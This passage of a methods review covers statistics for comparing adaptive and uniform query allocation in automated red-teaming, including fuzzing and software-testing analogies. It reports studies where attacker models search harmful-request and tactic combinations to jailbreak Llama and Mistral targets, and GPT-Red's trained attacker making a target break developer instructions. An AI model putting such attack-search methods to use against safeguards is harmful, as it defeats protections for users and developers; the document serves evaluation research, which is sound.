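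Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance. If a researcher tests after 10 runs, finds no significant difference, adds 10 more and tests again, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) avoided this when it compared targeted and random ways of allocating a budget for synthetic training images. After an inconclusive result with three seeds per arm, it ran a separate study with eight per arm instead of adding five to the old one. The gap in the new study was 0.0024, well below the 0.0069 its rule required.

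### Shared seeds, shared targets and replay

Pairing can reduce noise without extra queries, because whatever affects both arms equally drops out of the difference between them. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the effect of running both arms on the same n seeds:

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) × Cov(adaptive, uniform)

The gain from pairing depends on the covariance, or how much the seeds that are good for one arm are also good for the other. If the arms have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9, pairing removes 90% of the variance, and 22 pairs are as precise as 220 independent runs per arm. Sharma compared government policies in a simulated economy with 22 shared seeds, and pairing narrowed the 95% interval for one measure of inequality from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027]. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate less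 precise.

Red teams shouldn't expect correlations as high as Sharma's. The two Go-Explore rules ran on the same five seeds, but their correlation was only about 0.28, and pairing removed about 11% of the variance. One reason for weak correlations is that the two arms stop using the same random numbers for the same events. If the adaptive arm skips a scenario that the uniform arm tries, every later draw from a shared stream goes to a different event. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulated epidemics, where one extra infection changes the random numbers everyone afterwards receives. It proposes tying each random number to an event. In red teaming, the third attempt at scenario 12 would then get the same number in both arms, whenever it happens. This works only for randomness that the researchers control, which may not include the target's responses.

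Studies with several targets can run both arms on each target and test the differences between the arms, as *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) did with five meeting transcripts. The target is then the unit of analysis, so three runs on each of five targets give five observations, not 15. The targets must also be reasonably independent, so three versions of one model should not count as three targets. Krishnamachari recommends randomising the order of the arms within each pair, which matters for hosted models because a provider may update the model partway through the study.

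Replay goes further by giving every policy the same recorded outcomes. Once Maji and Ghose Chowdhury had their 824 trials, they could compare six policies at seven budgets, 30 times each, without new queries. Replay assumes that the order of trials doesn't affect their outcomes. That is reasonable when every trial starts afresh, but not when the target retains information from earlier conversations or the provider tightens its filters in response to attacks. Replay also needs a fixed set of test cases, because a newly generated prompt has no recorded response.

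The spread of the 30 airline replays measures how much the order of trials matters, not how much new trials would differ. At 700 trials, for example, the full policy scored 2.6 points less than a simpler adaptive rule, out of about 1,056, with a p-value of about one in a million. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury rightly dismiss the difference as unimportant. The p-value is so small because 700 trials use up 85% of the recordings, so shuffling them changes little.

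Some scenarios had only six recorded trials. A scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six, and it would then never fail in a replay. To allow for this, researchers can redraw each scenario's trials with replacement before every replay. If they want conclusions about airline scenarios in general, they should redraw the scenarios too.

### Many budgets and many policies

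A study with seven budgets and several policies can produce dozens of comparisons. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 51%. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury ran 14 such tests, comparing their full policy with two other adaptive policies at each budget, and corrected them with Holm's method. The method multiplies the smallest p-value by 14, the next by 13 and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. Against the simpler rule, the full policy led clearly at 50, 300 and 500 trials, but the differences at 100, 150 and 200 were not significant.

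Agreement across budgets is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* reports results at 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 queries, and notes that these are stages of one search. A lucky hit at query 10 would therefore raise all five results.

To avoid a test at every budget, a team can summarise each run by the area under its budget curve, which is the run's average number of discoveries over all budgets up to the limit. In a run of 500 queries, a discovery at query 50 adds about 0.9 to this average and one at query 450 adds about 0.1. The area suits a team that may have to stop at any time. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) proposes a similar curve for fuzzers that plots distinct bugs against time, where a steeper slope means a faster search.

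The area can hide a crossing between two methods' success curves, though. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the tree search leads at small call limits, but repeated perturbation has the higher average success rate over limits of 1 to 100 calls (62.5% versus 60.9%, interpolating between the reported budgets).

The bias from reporting only the best of several policies can be large. If ten policies are equally good and each has one run, the best will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above their common mean. With a standard deviation of 7 hits, it would look 11 hits better than it is. Freezing the chosen policy's settings and estimating the difference from fresh runs of both arms removes this bias, but correcting the p-values does not. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) similarly evaluates its search on test data that the search never saw, because its theory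 covers comparisons of fixed prompts but not a search that writes new prompts in response to results.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) compared teams of language models on 30 shared seeds and calculated its intervals over seeds instead of individual episodes. To keep planned and unplanned comparisons apart, it fixed four primary comparisons before running anything and labeled those it added after seeing results as exploratory.

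### A precise null result from paper-acceptance predictors

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a comparison of adaptive and random search with unusual precision, though it is not a red-teaming study. Yang and Wang searched for combinations of paragraph edits that would raise a research paper's score from two models that predict acceptance.

A lightweight classifier guided both searches, without feedback from either target. Adaptive search repeatedly added the edit that most improved the classifier's score. Random search tried random combinations of edits and kept the one the classifier scored highest. Both could use up to 512 classifier evaluations per paper, although adaptive search could stop early. Yang and Wang ran two seeds on each of 128 papers, averaged the two differences for each paper, and calculated intervals by resampling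 papers. Edited papers that failed a final check for unchanged meaning stayed in the analysis with zero gain.

The table shows the advantage of adaptive over random search at 512 evaluations, measured in standard deviations of a scorer's ratings across unedited papers. The planned tests used bfloat16, a number format that rounds heavily. Rounding error dominated the small changes in score, so Yang and Wang rescored everything in 32-bit precision.

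| Scorer | Advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding classifier | 0.011 | 0.008 to 0.013 |
| First target, bfloat16 | 0.0021 | −0.0190 to 0.0240 |
| First target, 32-bit | −0.0152 | −0.0328 to 0.0015 |
| Second target, bfloat16 | −0.0005 | −0.0136 to 0.0124 |
| Second target, 32-bit | −0.0060 | −0.0218 to 0.0089 |

Adaptive search did not measurably outperform random search on either target. Yang and Wang then ask whether the targets could have gained as much as the classifier did, which was 0.011. The planned analysis can't exclude a gain of that size because it lies inside both bfloat16 intervals, but the 32-bit analysis can, since both of its intervals lie below 0.011. Reporting only "no significant difference" would leave this out.

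The exclusion is weaker than a planned equivalence test because the 0.011 comes from the same study and the 32-bit scoring was added later. Yang and Wang acknowledge this, and they don't treat compatibility with zero as proof of equivalence. The scope is also narrow, since adaptive search only slightly beat random search even on the classifier's own score, leaving little advantage to transfer to the targets.

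### Recording changes to the plan

A preregistered plan is a dated document, written before the main runs, that fixes the primary measure, budget, margin, number of runs, test and stopping rule. Plans often have to change, and readers need to know whether the researchers had seen results before they made a change.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, includes a table of ten numbered amendments to the plan for a simulation that compares ways of allocating a testing budget. Each entry gives the change and its timing relative to the main run:

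| Timing | Amendments |
|---|---|
| Before the main run | Replace an exact prediction with a bound and a ranking; narrow the scope of two hypotheses |
| In use before the main run, recorded after it | Add a secondary test; change one policy's exploration rule |
| After the main run | Correct the number of episodes; retract a budget comparison; report one result separately by budget; correct an assumed range of rates; check the effect of multiple testing; restrict one analysis to the relevant stages |

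The retracted comparison seemed to show the effect of a budget 39 times as large. But the adversary also behaved differently in the larger-budget runs, so the comparison couldn't separate the two effects. Singh left the retraction in the table, where anyone who had seen the earlier claim can find it. The two amendments in the middle row are the weakest part of the record, because readers have to trust the author about when the amendments took effect.

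Other studies record details that Singh's table lacks. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) separates amendments, which record what the researchers knew at the time, from deviations they discovered only afterwards. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) kept its plan and amendments in a single document that the researchers could add to but not rewrite. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), most amendments came before the runs or analyses they governed but after earlier results. The paper describes the predictions in one of them as "not blind".

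*When the harness decides success* (2026) lists each change with its date and its effect on the paper. One entry records that the study dropped a planned second run of every configuration and game after a cost check, when some results were already known. Red teams on a tight budget will be tempted to do the same, since repeat runs are expensive and rarely find anything new to report.

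## Working out why an adaptive policy did not win

When an adaptive policy finds no more than uniform sampling does, the reason may be the search space, the feedback, the budget or a bug in the code. Each calls for a different response, and researchers can often use their existing logs to tell them apart.

### When feedback can pay

Feedback leads to more discoveries only under three conditions. Categories must fail at different rates, because otherwise it doesn't matter where the queries go. Early results must predict later ones. And the policy must identify the high-yield categories while enough budget remains to exploit them.

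Further hits are easier to predict from early results than new distinct failures are. To find distinct failures, a policy needs a signal about units that haven't failed yet, and that signal is harder to get.

Suppose a search space has 50 categories, and the target fails on 20% of queries in one category and 1% in each of the other 49. A round-robin of 200 queries sends four to each category. The bad category produces at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, and on average 49 × (1 − 0.99⁴) = 1.9 of the other categories do too. An adaptive policy that waits for these results on a budget of 200 has no queries left to act on them, so it averages the same 2.8 failures as uniform sampling.

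On a budget of 2,000 it still has 1,800 queries. Suppose it sends them all to the category with the most failures so far and breaks ties at random. The table shows how it does after exploring for different lengths of time:

| Queries spent exploring | Chance of picking the bad category | Average hits in 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 82 |
| 200 | 36% | 143 |
| 500 | 64% | 204 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 191 |
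| 2,000 (uniform) | – | 28 |

A policy that explores too briefly usually picks the wrong category, and one that explores too long has little budget left for the right one. The 200-query version averages five times as many hits as uniform sampling, but it loses in the 64% of runs where it settles on a wrong category and ends with about 20 hits. A study with only a few runs could easily report that it lost to uniform sampling. A policy that kept updating would do better than any version in the table, since it would abandon a category after 50 queries without a hit.

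A small budget doesn't rule out a gain. With 200 queries, committing to one category after the first 50 would raise the average from 2.8 hits to 7.0, but five runs in six would pick the wrong one.

### Random testing against partition testing

Software testers have argued about a related question since the late 1970s. Partition testing divides a program's possible inputs into parts and takes some tests from each, while random testing draws from the whole set. Simulations in the 1980s found only a small difference between the two, although many testers had expected partition testing to win easily because it uses knowledge of the program.

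Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out when each method detects more faults. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, restate their main result and extend it. Let θ be the share of all inputs that cause a failure, θᵢ the share in part i, n the number of tests and nᵢ the number in part i. The chances of finding at least one failure are:

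P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

P(partition) = 1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

Weyuker and Jeng showed that if all parts have the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is never worse than random testing. If the failing inputs are also spread evenly over the parts, the two methods do equally well. Chen and colleagues allow parts of different sizes. They report a proof that giving each part tests in proportion to its size is the only allocation that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are.

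For example, suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, 90 of which fail, and a tester splits them into a part with 900 inputs and a part with 100. With ten tests, the chances of finding a failure are:

| Allocation | All failures in the large part | All failures in the small part |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61% | 61% |
| Nine tests and one test (proportional) | 61% | 90% |
| Five tests each | 41% | Over 99.9% |

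Any departure from proportional shares is therefore a guess about where the failures are, and an adaptive policy bases that guess on feedback. If the feedback is uninformative and the units are otherwise alike, concentrating the budget does not change the expected number of hits but lowers the expected number of distinct failures.

The theorem assumes that testers know nothing about where failures lie, and it covers only fixed allocations. Gutjahr (1999) argues that the earlier comparisons overrated random testing because they treated the failure rates as known. When he modeled the rates as uncertain, partition testing compared more favorably. This supports choosing round-robin over independent draws, but it doesn't show that feedback helps.

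### When better choices cost too much

A policy can choose its tests well and still lose if choosing takes too long. Böhme and Paul (2015) compare random testing with an ideal systematic tester in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*. They divide a program's inputs into parts, each of which either always fails or never fails. The systematic tester never samples the same part twice, but each of its tests takes c times as long as a random one.

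Random testing progresses quickly at first, then increasingly samples parts it has already seen. The systematic tester progresses at a steady rate. With 100 equal parts and c = 2, random testing has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, and the systematic tester has covered 40%. Both reach 80% coverage after 160 units.

For systematic testing to cover a share x of the inputs sooner than random testing, a systematic test must take less than about 1/(ex − ex²) times as long as a random test, where e is 2.718. For 90% coverage this is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41. This upper limit is generous, since with equal parts the break-even point is only about 26 milliseconds.

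Böhme and Paul also analyse a fixed time budget. Suppose 15 errors are spread over 1,000 equal parts, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one (c = 2). After 800 units of time, random testing would find 8.2 errors and systematic testing 6. After 1,600, both would have found 12. They propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing once the expected wait for the next new part exceeds c. In this example, the switch comes when random testing has covered half the parts.

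In red teaming, c is the total resources an adaptive query uses, such as time or tokens, divided by the total a uniform query uses. If the target takes ten seconds to respond and the policy takes one second to choose, c is 1.1. If a language model reads a long history before each choice, c measured in tokens could exceed 4. The limit doesn't apply directly to every adaptive policy, because the systematic tester only avoids repeats. A policy that learns which regions fail more often could justify a higher c.

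### Where adaptivity multiplies the result

Search theory gives a much more favorable result. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2014) considers one object hidden in one of M locations. Each look returns a noisy observation, drawn from one distribution at the object's location and another everywhere else. The searcher knows only the distribution for empty locations and wants to identify the object's location with a very small error probability P.

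Their adaptive scheme mostly looks wherever the object currently seems to be, with occasional checks elsewhere. When the object is present, the expected numbers of looks are approximately:

Adaptive: ln(1/P) / D

Equal frequency: M × ln(1/P) / D

D is the relative entropy between the two distributions, which measures how easily one can tell observations of the object from noise. For a given number of looks, adaptivity therefore multiplies the reliability exponent (the rate at which the chance of error shrinks) by M.

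For the 50 categories, D is about 0.43, so for a one-in-a-million chance of error these formulas give 32 looks for the adaptive scheme and about 1,600 for equal frequency. But 32 looks aren't enough to try every category once. The formulas describe the limit as P approaches zero, where finding the right category takes negligibly few looks compared with confirming it, whereas on a budget of 200 queries, finding it takes most of them.

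The model also assumes a single object that does not move, whereas a red team's target may have many weaknesses, and its provider may fix some of them during the test. If there is no object, even the best adaptive search must keep checking all M locations, and the factor of M returns. A red team that wants to show that no category fails often should therefore expect much less from adaptivity than one that wants to confirm a suspected weakness.

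### Eight adaptive policies that lost to equal shares

*Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing* (November 2026) contains an unusually complete diagnosis of a failed adaptive search. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. A fuzzer runs such a program on many generated inputs, keeps those that reach new code, and varies them further. The study tests these programs rather than language models, but it also involves dividing a budget among many units.

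The budget is measured in executions, each of which runs one transaction. Each contract counts as at most one discovery, made when the fuzzer first reports the type of vulnerability the contract is known to contain. The study recorded eight fuzzing runs on each of 143 contracts with known vulnerabilities and four on each of 350 contracts with inserted bugs. It then replayed these recordings under different allocation policies.

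To measure how much any policy could gain, the study calculated a *clairvoyant optimum*, the result for a planner who knows in advance how many executions each contract needs before its first correct report. The planner starts with the contracts that need the fewest executions and continues until the budget runs out. If four contracts need 3, 10, 40 and 200 executions and the budget is 60, the planner finds three vulnerabilities in 53 executions. Uniform allocation gives each contract 15 executions and finds two. The gap between uniform allocation and the optimum is the *headroom*.

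At an average of 100 executions per contract, uniform allocation reached 72% of the optimum on the first set of contracts and 70% on the second. An adaptive policy had plenty of room to improve on this, because contracts needed very different numbers of executions. Among those with a correct report, a quarter needed fewer than five executions and a quarter needed more than 170. The other 46% of contracts never produced a correct report in the recorded runs.

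The table shows how many of the 143 contracts had a correct report under uniform allocation, the optimum and five of the eight online policies, which adjust their choices as results come in. Each figure is an average over eight seeds.

| Allocation | 20 executions per contract | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant optimum | 62.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Uniform | 35.2 | 53.2 | 64.8 |
| EXP3, a standard bandit method | 34.1 | 53.1 | 64.8 |
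| UCB1, another bandit method | 32.9 | 52.9 | 64.5 |
| Drop a contract after any report | 34.9 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Follow the recent rate of new code | 33.2 | 43.5 | 46.8 |
| Avoid contracts that seem to have unseen behavior | 24.0 | 26.5 | 29.0 |

All eight alternatives scored below uniform sampling on the area under the budget curve, which aggregates results across all budgets. The best, EXP3, was 1.7% below and the worst was 44.2% below. The study tested seven of them again on the second set, where they also trailed uniform. Of 144 comparisons at single budgets, 91 significantly favored uniform and two significantly favored an alternative, fewer than expected by chance.

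Dropping a contract after any report did badly at large budgets, although it seems like a sensible way to find distinct failures. This was probably because reports of the wrong type also counted, so the policy abandoned some contracts before producing a report of the right type. A red-teaming policy could fail in the same way if it retires scenarios based on an unreliable judge's verdicts.

A real policy could not have captured all the headroom, because the clairvoyant planner also foresees which runs will happen to fail. Suppose 100 identical scenarios each fail on 10% of queries and the budget is 500. Uniform allocation finds 41 distinct failures on average, and a planner who knows when each failure will occur finds about 80. But no real policy can average more than 50, because each query has at most a 10% chance of finding a new failure. In this example, three quarters of the headroom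 comes from foreseeing chance outcomes. The contracts in the study differed in predictable ways, so chance probably accounted for a smaller share there, but the study doesn't separate its effect from that of the predictable differences.

### Why the feedback failed

The study first checked whether the policies responded to their feedback. Several aimed to increase code coverage, the amount of a program's code that the tests have run, and they did. At 100 executions per contract, UCB1 covered 14.4% more code than uniform allocation but produced slightly fewer correct reports. The software therefore worked as intended, but reaching new code did not lead to more detections.

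A direct test of the signals confirmed this. After 100 executions on each contract, the study took the contracts that had no correct report yet and ranked them by each of five signals, such as the amount of new code reached recently. It then checked which ones produced a correct report within the next 50 or 200 executions. The study scored each signal by its ranking AUC, the chance that the signal ranks a contract that is about to produce a correct report above one that isn't. The five signals scored between 0.32 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin flip.

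The worst policy in the table came from reversing a signal that scored 0.32. The signal was an estimate of how much behavior the fuzzer had not yet seen, and its low score may suggest that it would be useful in reverse. The reversed policy gave more budget to contracts with less unseen behavior, and it finished 50.2% below uniform at 100 executions per contract. It took budget away from contracts where the fuzzer was still making progress, and the signal was too weak to make up for that.

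The study then used synthetic oracles, artificial signals of known quality, to find out how good a signal would have to be for an adaptive policy to win. It compared oracles that ranked the contracts by how easily the fuzzer finds their vulnerabilities with oracles that estimated how many executions each contract would need.

| Information given to the allocator | Share of the headroom recovered at 100 executions per contract |
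|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 29% |
| Ranking with an AUC of about 0.9 | 10% |
| Exact costs | 100% |
| Costs with noise of σ = 0.25 | 78% |
| Costs with noise of σ = 0.5 | 61% |
| Costs with noise of σ = 1 | 25% |

At σ = 2, the estimates of how many executions each contract would need hurt more than they helped. The ranking recovers so little because it doesn't show whether a promising contract needs ten more executions or a thousand. For red teams that count distinct failures, a rough idea of how many queries each scenario will take may therefore be more useful than knowing which scenarios are most likely to fail.

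The choice of control could also have changed whether the adaptive policy appeared to win. Giving each contract equal time instead of equal executions raised the number of contracts with a correct report from 56.5 to 67.2 at the same total time. The best of four adaptive policies was 13.8% below this stronger baseline. If that gap applies at the same total time, the policy correctly reported about 58 contracts and would have narrowly beaten the equal-execution baseline in a comparison by time.

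Finally, the study built an offline allocator, which decides every contract's share before testing starts. It uses earlier fuzzing runs and features of each contract's code to predict the chance of a correct report at different budgets. Each contract first gets 15% of an equal share, and the rest of the budget goes wherever the predicted gain per execution is highest. After freezing this design, the study tested it on four new seeds per set. The allocator beat uniform allocation by 5.38% on the first set, 4.81% on the second, and 1.99% to 6.54% on three smaller sets.

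The offline allocator is an informed arm rather than an adaptive one, because its useful information came from past runs. Its success shows that at least some of the headroom was predictable. The gain does not account for the resources used in training. It also may not fully carry over to new programs, because the new seeds used the same contracts, and the 350 contracts in the second set are variants of only 50 originals. When the allocator made a prediction for one variant, its training data could include other variants of the same original.

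The negative result covers only these policies and one fuzzer, and the study's aggregate test can detect differences of about 2%. But the result held up under several changes. For example, when the study rescored the recordings as if the detectors had fired up to eight times earlier, the best adaptive policy never gained more than 1.7%.

### When a correct diagnosis brings no gain

An adaptive policy can fail even with perfect information, so weak signals can't fully explain failures like these. *Coverage, Not Credit* (Ge, 2026) studies how to divide a budget for tuning AI agents rather than for red teaming. Each agent has four modules, which plan, select a tool, call it and write the answer. The tuning method makes small random changes to the modules and keeps moving in directions that raise the success rate. Ge asks whether more of these trials should go to the module that causes most of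 the failures.

He began with a simulation in which the weakest module was known, so an oracle policy could always favor it. Across four versions with ten seeds each, the oracle never beat an equal split. Concentrating the budget on the wrong module lowered the average success rate during tuning by up to 22 percentage points (0.220 AUC, which here means the area under the success curve, not the ranking AUC above).

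Experiments with real language models gave similar results. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one policy sent 97% of its trials to the module responsible for seven of the eight remaining failures. It scored 0.003 below the equal split. A policy that sent all of each round's trials to one randomly chosen module scored 0.074 below.

The tuning method helps explain why correctly identifying the weakest module helped so little. Extra trials on a module make the direction of its next change more accurate but don't make the change larger, so the weakest module gains little from more than an equal share of the trials. Searching for distinct failures also has diminishing returns, because each further query to a scenario is less likely to find a new one.

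Ge also found that the module with the most failures may not be the one that can improve the most. In a function-calling test, the tool-calling module received 80% of the blame, but when he gave each module the whole budget in turn, only the answer-writing module improved noticeably. This result comes from only four seeds, and the answer-writing task was unusually easy to learn because the correct answer was always the same word.

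Giving every module at least one trial in each round removed most of the harm from concentrating trials badly. In the function-calling test, this moved the policy that followed the blame from 0.107 below the equal split to 0.026 above it, and the 0.026 difference was not significant. A red team can do the same by reserving, say, a tenth of each batch for a round-robin over all categories. This limits the harm from a misleading signal, but it also leaves a tenth fewer queries for a good signal to direct.

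In the one exception to the study's negative result, a milder form of routing beat the equal split by 4.7 points in six seeds on functions the agents had not seen during tuning. On the original tasks, Ge's equivalence tests could rule out only gains of 2 points or more.

### When nearly all prompts behave alike

In the third case, changing the question while keeping the same policy, prompts and target turned a null result into a large gain. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate a model's behavior with as few responses as possible. In one experiment, they sent 100 harmful prompts to GPT-4o mini and estimated how many it refuses more than 95% of the time. Their adaptive policies chose whichever prompt would most reduce uncertainty about this number, and the control cycled through the prompts in round-robin order.

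The adaptive policies had no significant advantage. The model refused most of the prompts nearly every time, so most of them needed many repeats to confirm that the refusal rate was above 95%. The adaptive policies and the round-robin therefore spent their budgets on mostly the same prompts.

If every refusal rate is equally plausible at the start, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be 95% sure that it is above 80%. With the lower threshold, a policy can settle the easy prompts quickly and use the rest of its budget on the doubtful ones. Kher and colleagues found that, at thresholds of 80% or lower, one of their adaptive policies needed 54% to 84% fewer responses than the round-robin for the same accuracy.

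On three other benchmarks, where prompts varied more, the same policy also needed fewer responses, 43% to 44% fewer on the two that test AI agents and more than 50% fewer on the third. The aim throughout was estimation rather than discovery, so the savings don't carry over directly to red teaming. But a red team whose target refuses nearly everything faces the same difficulty, because the categories all look alike for most of a short run.

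### A procedure for diagnosing a loss

A team whose adaptive policy did not win can work through four steps, starting with the logs of the uniform arm, which cover every unit evenly.

1. Measure the headroom. For hits, the best allocation sends everything to the unit with the highest failure rate. For distinct failures, it funds the units with the cheapest first failures. Choose the allocation from half of the runs and score it on the other half, to remove the part that is luck. If 50 categories all fail 5% of the time and each gets 20 queries, the worst-looking one will show a failure rate of about 18%, and a team that trusts this figure will see headroom where there is none. If little remains after this check, uniform sampling is good enough at that budget and no redesign will help much. Headroom changes with the budget, so a policy that loses at one may win at another, as some attacks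 did in the comparison by He and colleagues.

2. Test whether the signals predict. Cut the uniform log at several points and calculate how well the policy's signal at each point ranks the units by what they produce afterwards. The outcome has to be the one that the study scores, so a signal for distinct failures has to predict new ones rather than repeats. Then replay the policy with the true failure rates in place of its signal. If the policy loses even with perfect information, the fault lies in how it turns information into an allocation. It is also worth checking whether the policy improves the quantity it is designed to pursue, as the fuzzing study did with coverage. If it doesn't, there may be a bug.

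3. Price the exploration. Round-robin exploration costs nothing relative to the uniform arm, which spends those queries in the same way, but it shortens the time in which the policy can pull ahead. If exploration takes E queries out of a budget of B, the policy can gain at most (B − E) × (a − u) hits, where a is the failure rate of the best unit and u is the average rate. In the 50-category example, exploring for 500 of 2,000 queries leaves a maximum gain of 1,500 × (0.20 − 0.014), or about 280 hits. The actual gain was about 177 because the policy often picked a wrong category. Any extra time or tokens that the policy spends on its choices reduce the gain further if the arms share a budget in those units.

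4. Decide what to change. If there is headroom but no signal predicts it, look for a new signal or for records from earlier tests, which is what worked for the smart contracts. If the signal is good but arrives too late, use a larger budget, merge similar categories so that each gets more queries, or start from prior knowledge. If the signal is good and arrives in time, the policy probably concentrates too much or too little, and a minimum share for every unit is a cheap first fix.

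Replay makes it easy to try many redesigns on the same logs, so the version that does best needs fresh runs of both the adaptive and uniform arms, like any policy picked as the best of several.

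## Comparisons in which adaptive policies won

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* reports one of the widest margins in favor of an adaptive policy. The search space pairs 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics, for about 672 million combinations. Each combination becomes an instruction to an attacker model, which writes the prompt sent to the target.

The control picks a request and a tactic at random. The adaptive arm draws 500 random combinations before each query, and a small neural network estimates how likely each one is to succeed. The policy picks one by Thompson sampling, and the network then learns from the judge's verdict. The network receives each text as ten numbers, with similar texts close together, so a success on one request also raises the estimates for similar requests. Without this, the network could learn almost nothing about the 672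 million combinations from 10,000 queries.

Both arms ran 10,000 trials on each of three targets, with the same attacker model, judge and filter for off-topic prompts, and took about the same time. The adaptive arm could not reuse a combination that had succeeded. The control had no such rule, but 10,000 random draws from a space this large almost never repeat.

The study tested an aggressive policy that concentrates quickly on what works and a milder one that explores more:

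| Target | Hits: random | Hits: milder | Hits: aggressive | Distinct requests: random | Distinct requests: milder | Distinct requests: aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 | 3,626 | 5,673 | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 | 2,465 | 5,579 | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

The aggressive policy succeeded in 55.8% of trials on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 18.3% for random combination, and in 45.0% on Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8%. The paper reports no repeat runs or intervals, so the spread between adaptive runs is unknown. It would have to be very large to explain the aggressive policy's gains of 31 to 38 percentage points, each of which would exceed three standard deviations even if the standard deviation between runs were 10 points. The milder policy's gains of 6 to 11 points are less certain,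 although all three are in the same direction.

### Hits and distinct requests

Counting distinct requests reverses the ranking of the two adaptive policies. On Llama 3.3 70B, the aggressive policy had 3,749 more hits than random combination but succeeded with 137 more distinct requests. The milder policy had 635 more hits and succeeded with 477 more distinct requests. It also led on distinct requests on the other two targets.

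On Llama 3.3 70B, the aggressive policy found 3,435 distinct tactics, compared with 2,136 for the milder policy and 1,696 for random combination. A team would therefore prefer the aggressive policy for learning which tactics work and the milder one for learning which harmful requests get through. The milder policy also found more than random combination without narrowing its range of topics. The average cosine similarity between its successful requests was 0.155, compared with 0.164 for random combination and 0.240 for the aggressive policy.

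The best evidence that adaptation can increase both total hits and distinct successful requests comes from a variant with three tactics in each instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, an aggressive policy had 3,711 hits and succeeded with 2,725 distinct requests, while random combination had 1,771 hits and succeeded with 1,709 distinct requests. The gain in distinct requests was 59% on Llama and 53% on Mistral.

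The same judge guided the adaptive policy and scored both arms, so some of the advantage may come from the judge's errors. The paper's examples of successful requests include one for details of a businessman's Bitcoin investments, which many people would not consider harmful. A later test used a different judge and up to 150 attempts per request, and the policy succeeded on 100% of requests on one target and 93.4% on another. But that test had no random arm, and with 150 attempts, random sampling with even a 3% chance of success per attempt would succeed on 99% of requests.

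### Sequential attempts against independent ones

*GPT-Red* tests the effect of feedback within a single problem. In each problem, an attacker model tries to write a message that makes the target, a GPT-5-series model, break an instruction from its developer. The message can be any text. In the non-adaptive arm, which uses best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes N independent attempts. In the adaptive arm, the same attacker makes N attempts in sequence and sees the result of each before writing the next. The comparison by He and colleagues lacked this best-of-N control for its tree search.

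The arms are matched on target queries, and a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. The sequential arm solved a larger share of problems, and its lead grew with the number of queries. *GPT-Red* shows this only as plotted curves, without printed values, and does not state the number of runs. The experiment therefore supports a positive discovery advantage that increases with the budget, but it gives no figure for A(B) at any budget.

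After an attempt, the attacker in the sequential arm could see the verdict, the target's full response, judge models' comments and the probabilities the target had assigned to its words. It also had a terminal for writing and editing its attempts. *GPT-Red* does not specify whether the independent arm had one too. If not, the terminal may explain part of the gap.

Feedback can save many queries when each answer rules out many possibilities. For example, a later, trained attacker found a secret four-digit number by repeatedly narrowing the range. With yes-or-no answers that halve the range each time, 14 queries are enough to find any of the 10,000 possible numbers, whereas independent guesses would take 10,000 on average. Most weaknesses lack this structure, but a refusal that includes a reason can also rule out many possible next attempts.

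The result is compatible with that of He and colleagues. Their searches used small attacker models, and their non-adaptive arm sampled from a different space.

### The effect of training

The headline results in *GPT-Red* compare a trained attacker with an untrained one. OpenAI trained the attacker against many target models, using about as much computing power as it uses for the later training stages of a production model. The untrained attacker is GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built the trained one from. Both can query the target and respond to what they see, so both are adaptive, and the results don't compare adaptive attacks with uniform sampling.

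On ten data-theft scenarios, with three runs per attacker, GPT-5.5 and the trained attacker made similar progress on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones, while the trained attacker kept finding successful attacks. This comparison measures the effect of training when both attackers use the same number of tokens, but it doesn't count the queries used in training. Another comparison gives GPT-5.5 either a single attempt or repeated access to the target. Repeated access raises its success rate, but it provides more attempts as well as feedback, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback either.

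*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* has a more useful test of training. It took aggressive policies that had learned on one target, froze them, and ran them for 5,000 trials on another. On the new target, these frozen policies are informed arms:

| Target | Random | Frozen policy from the other target | Policy that learned on this target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
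| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

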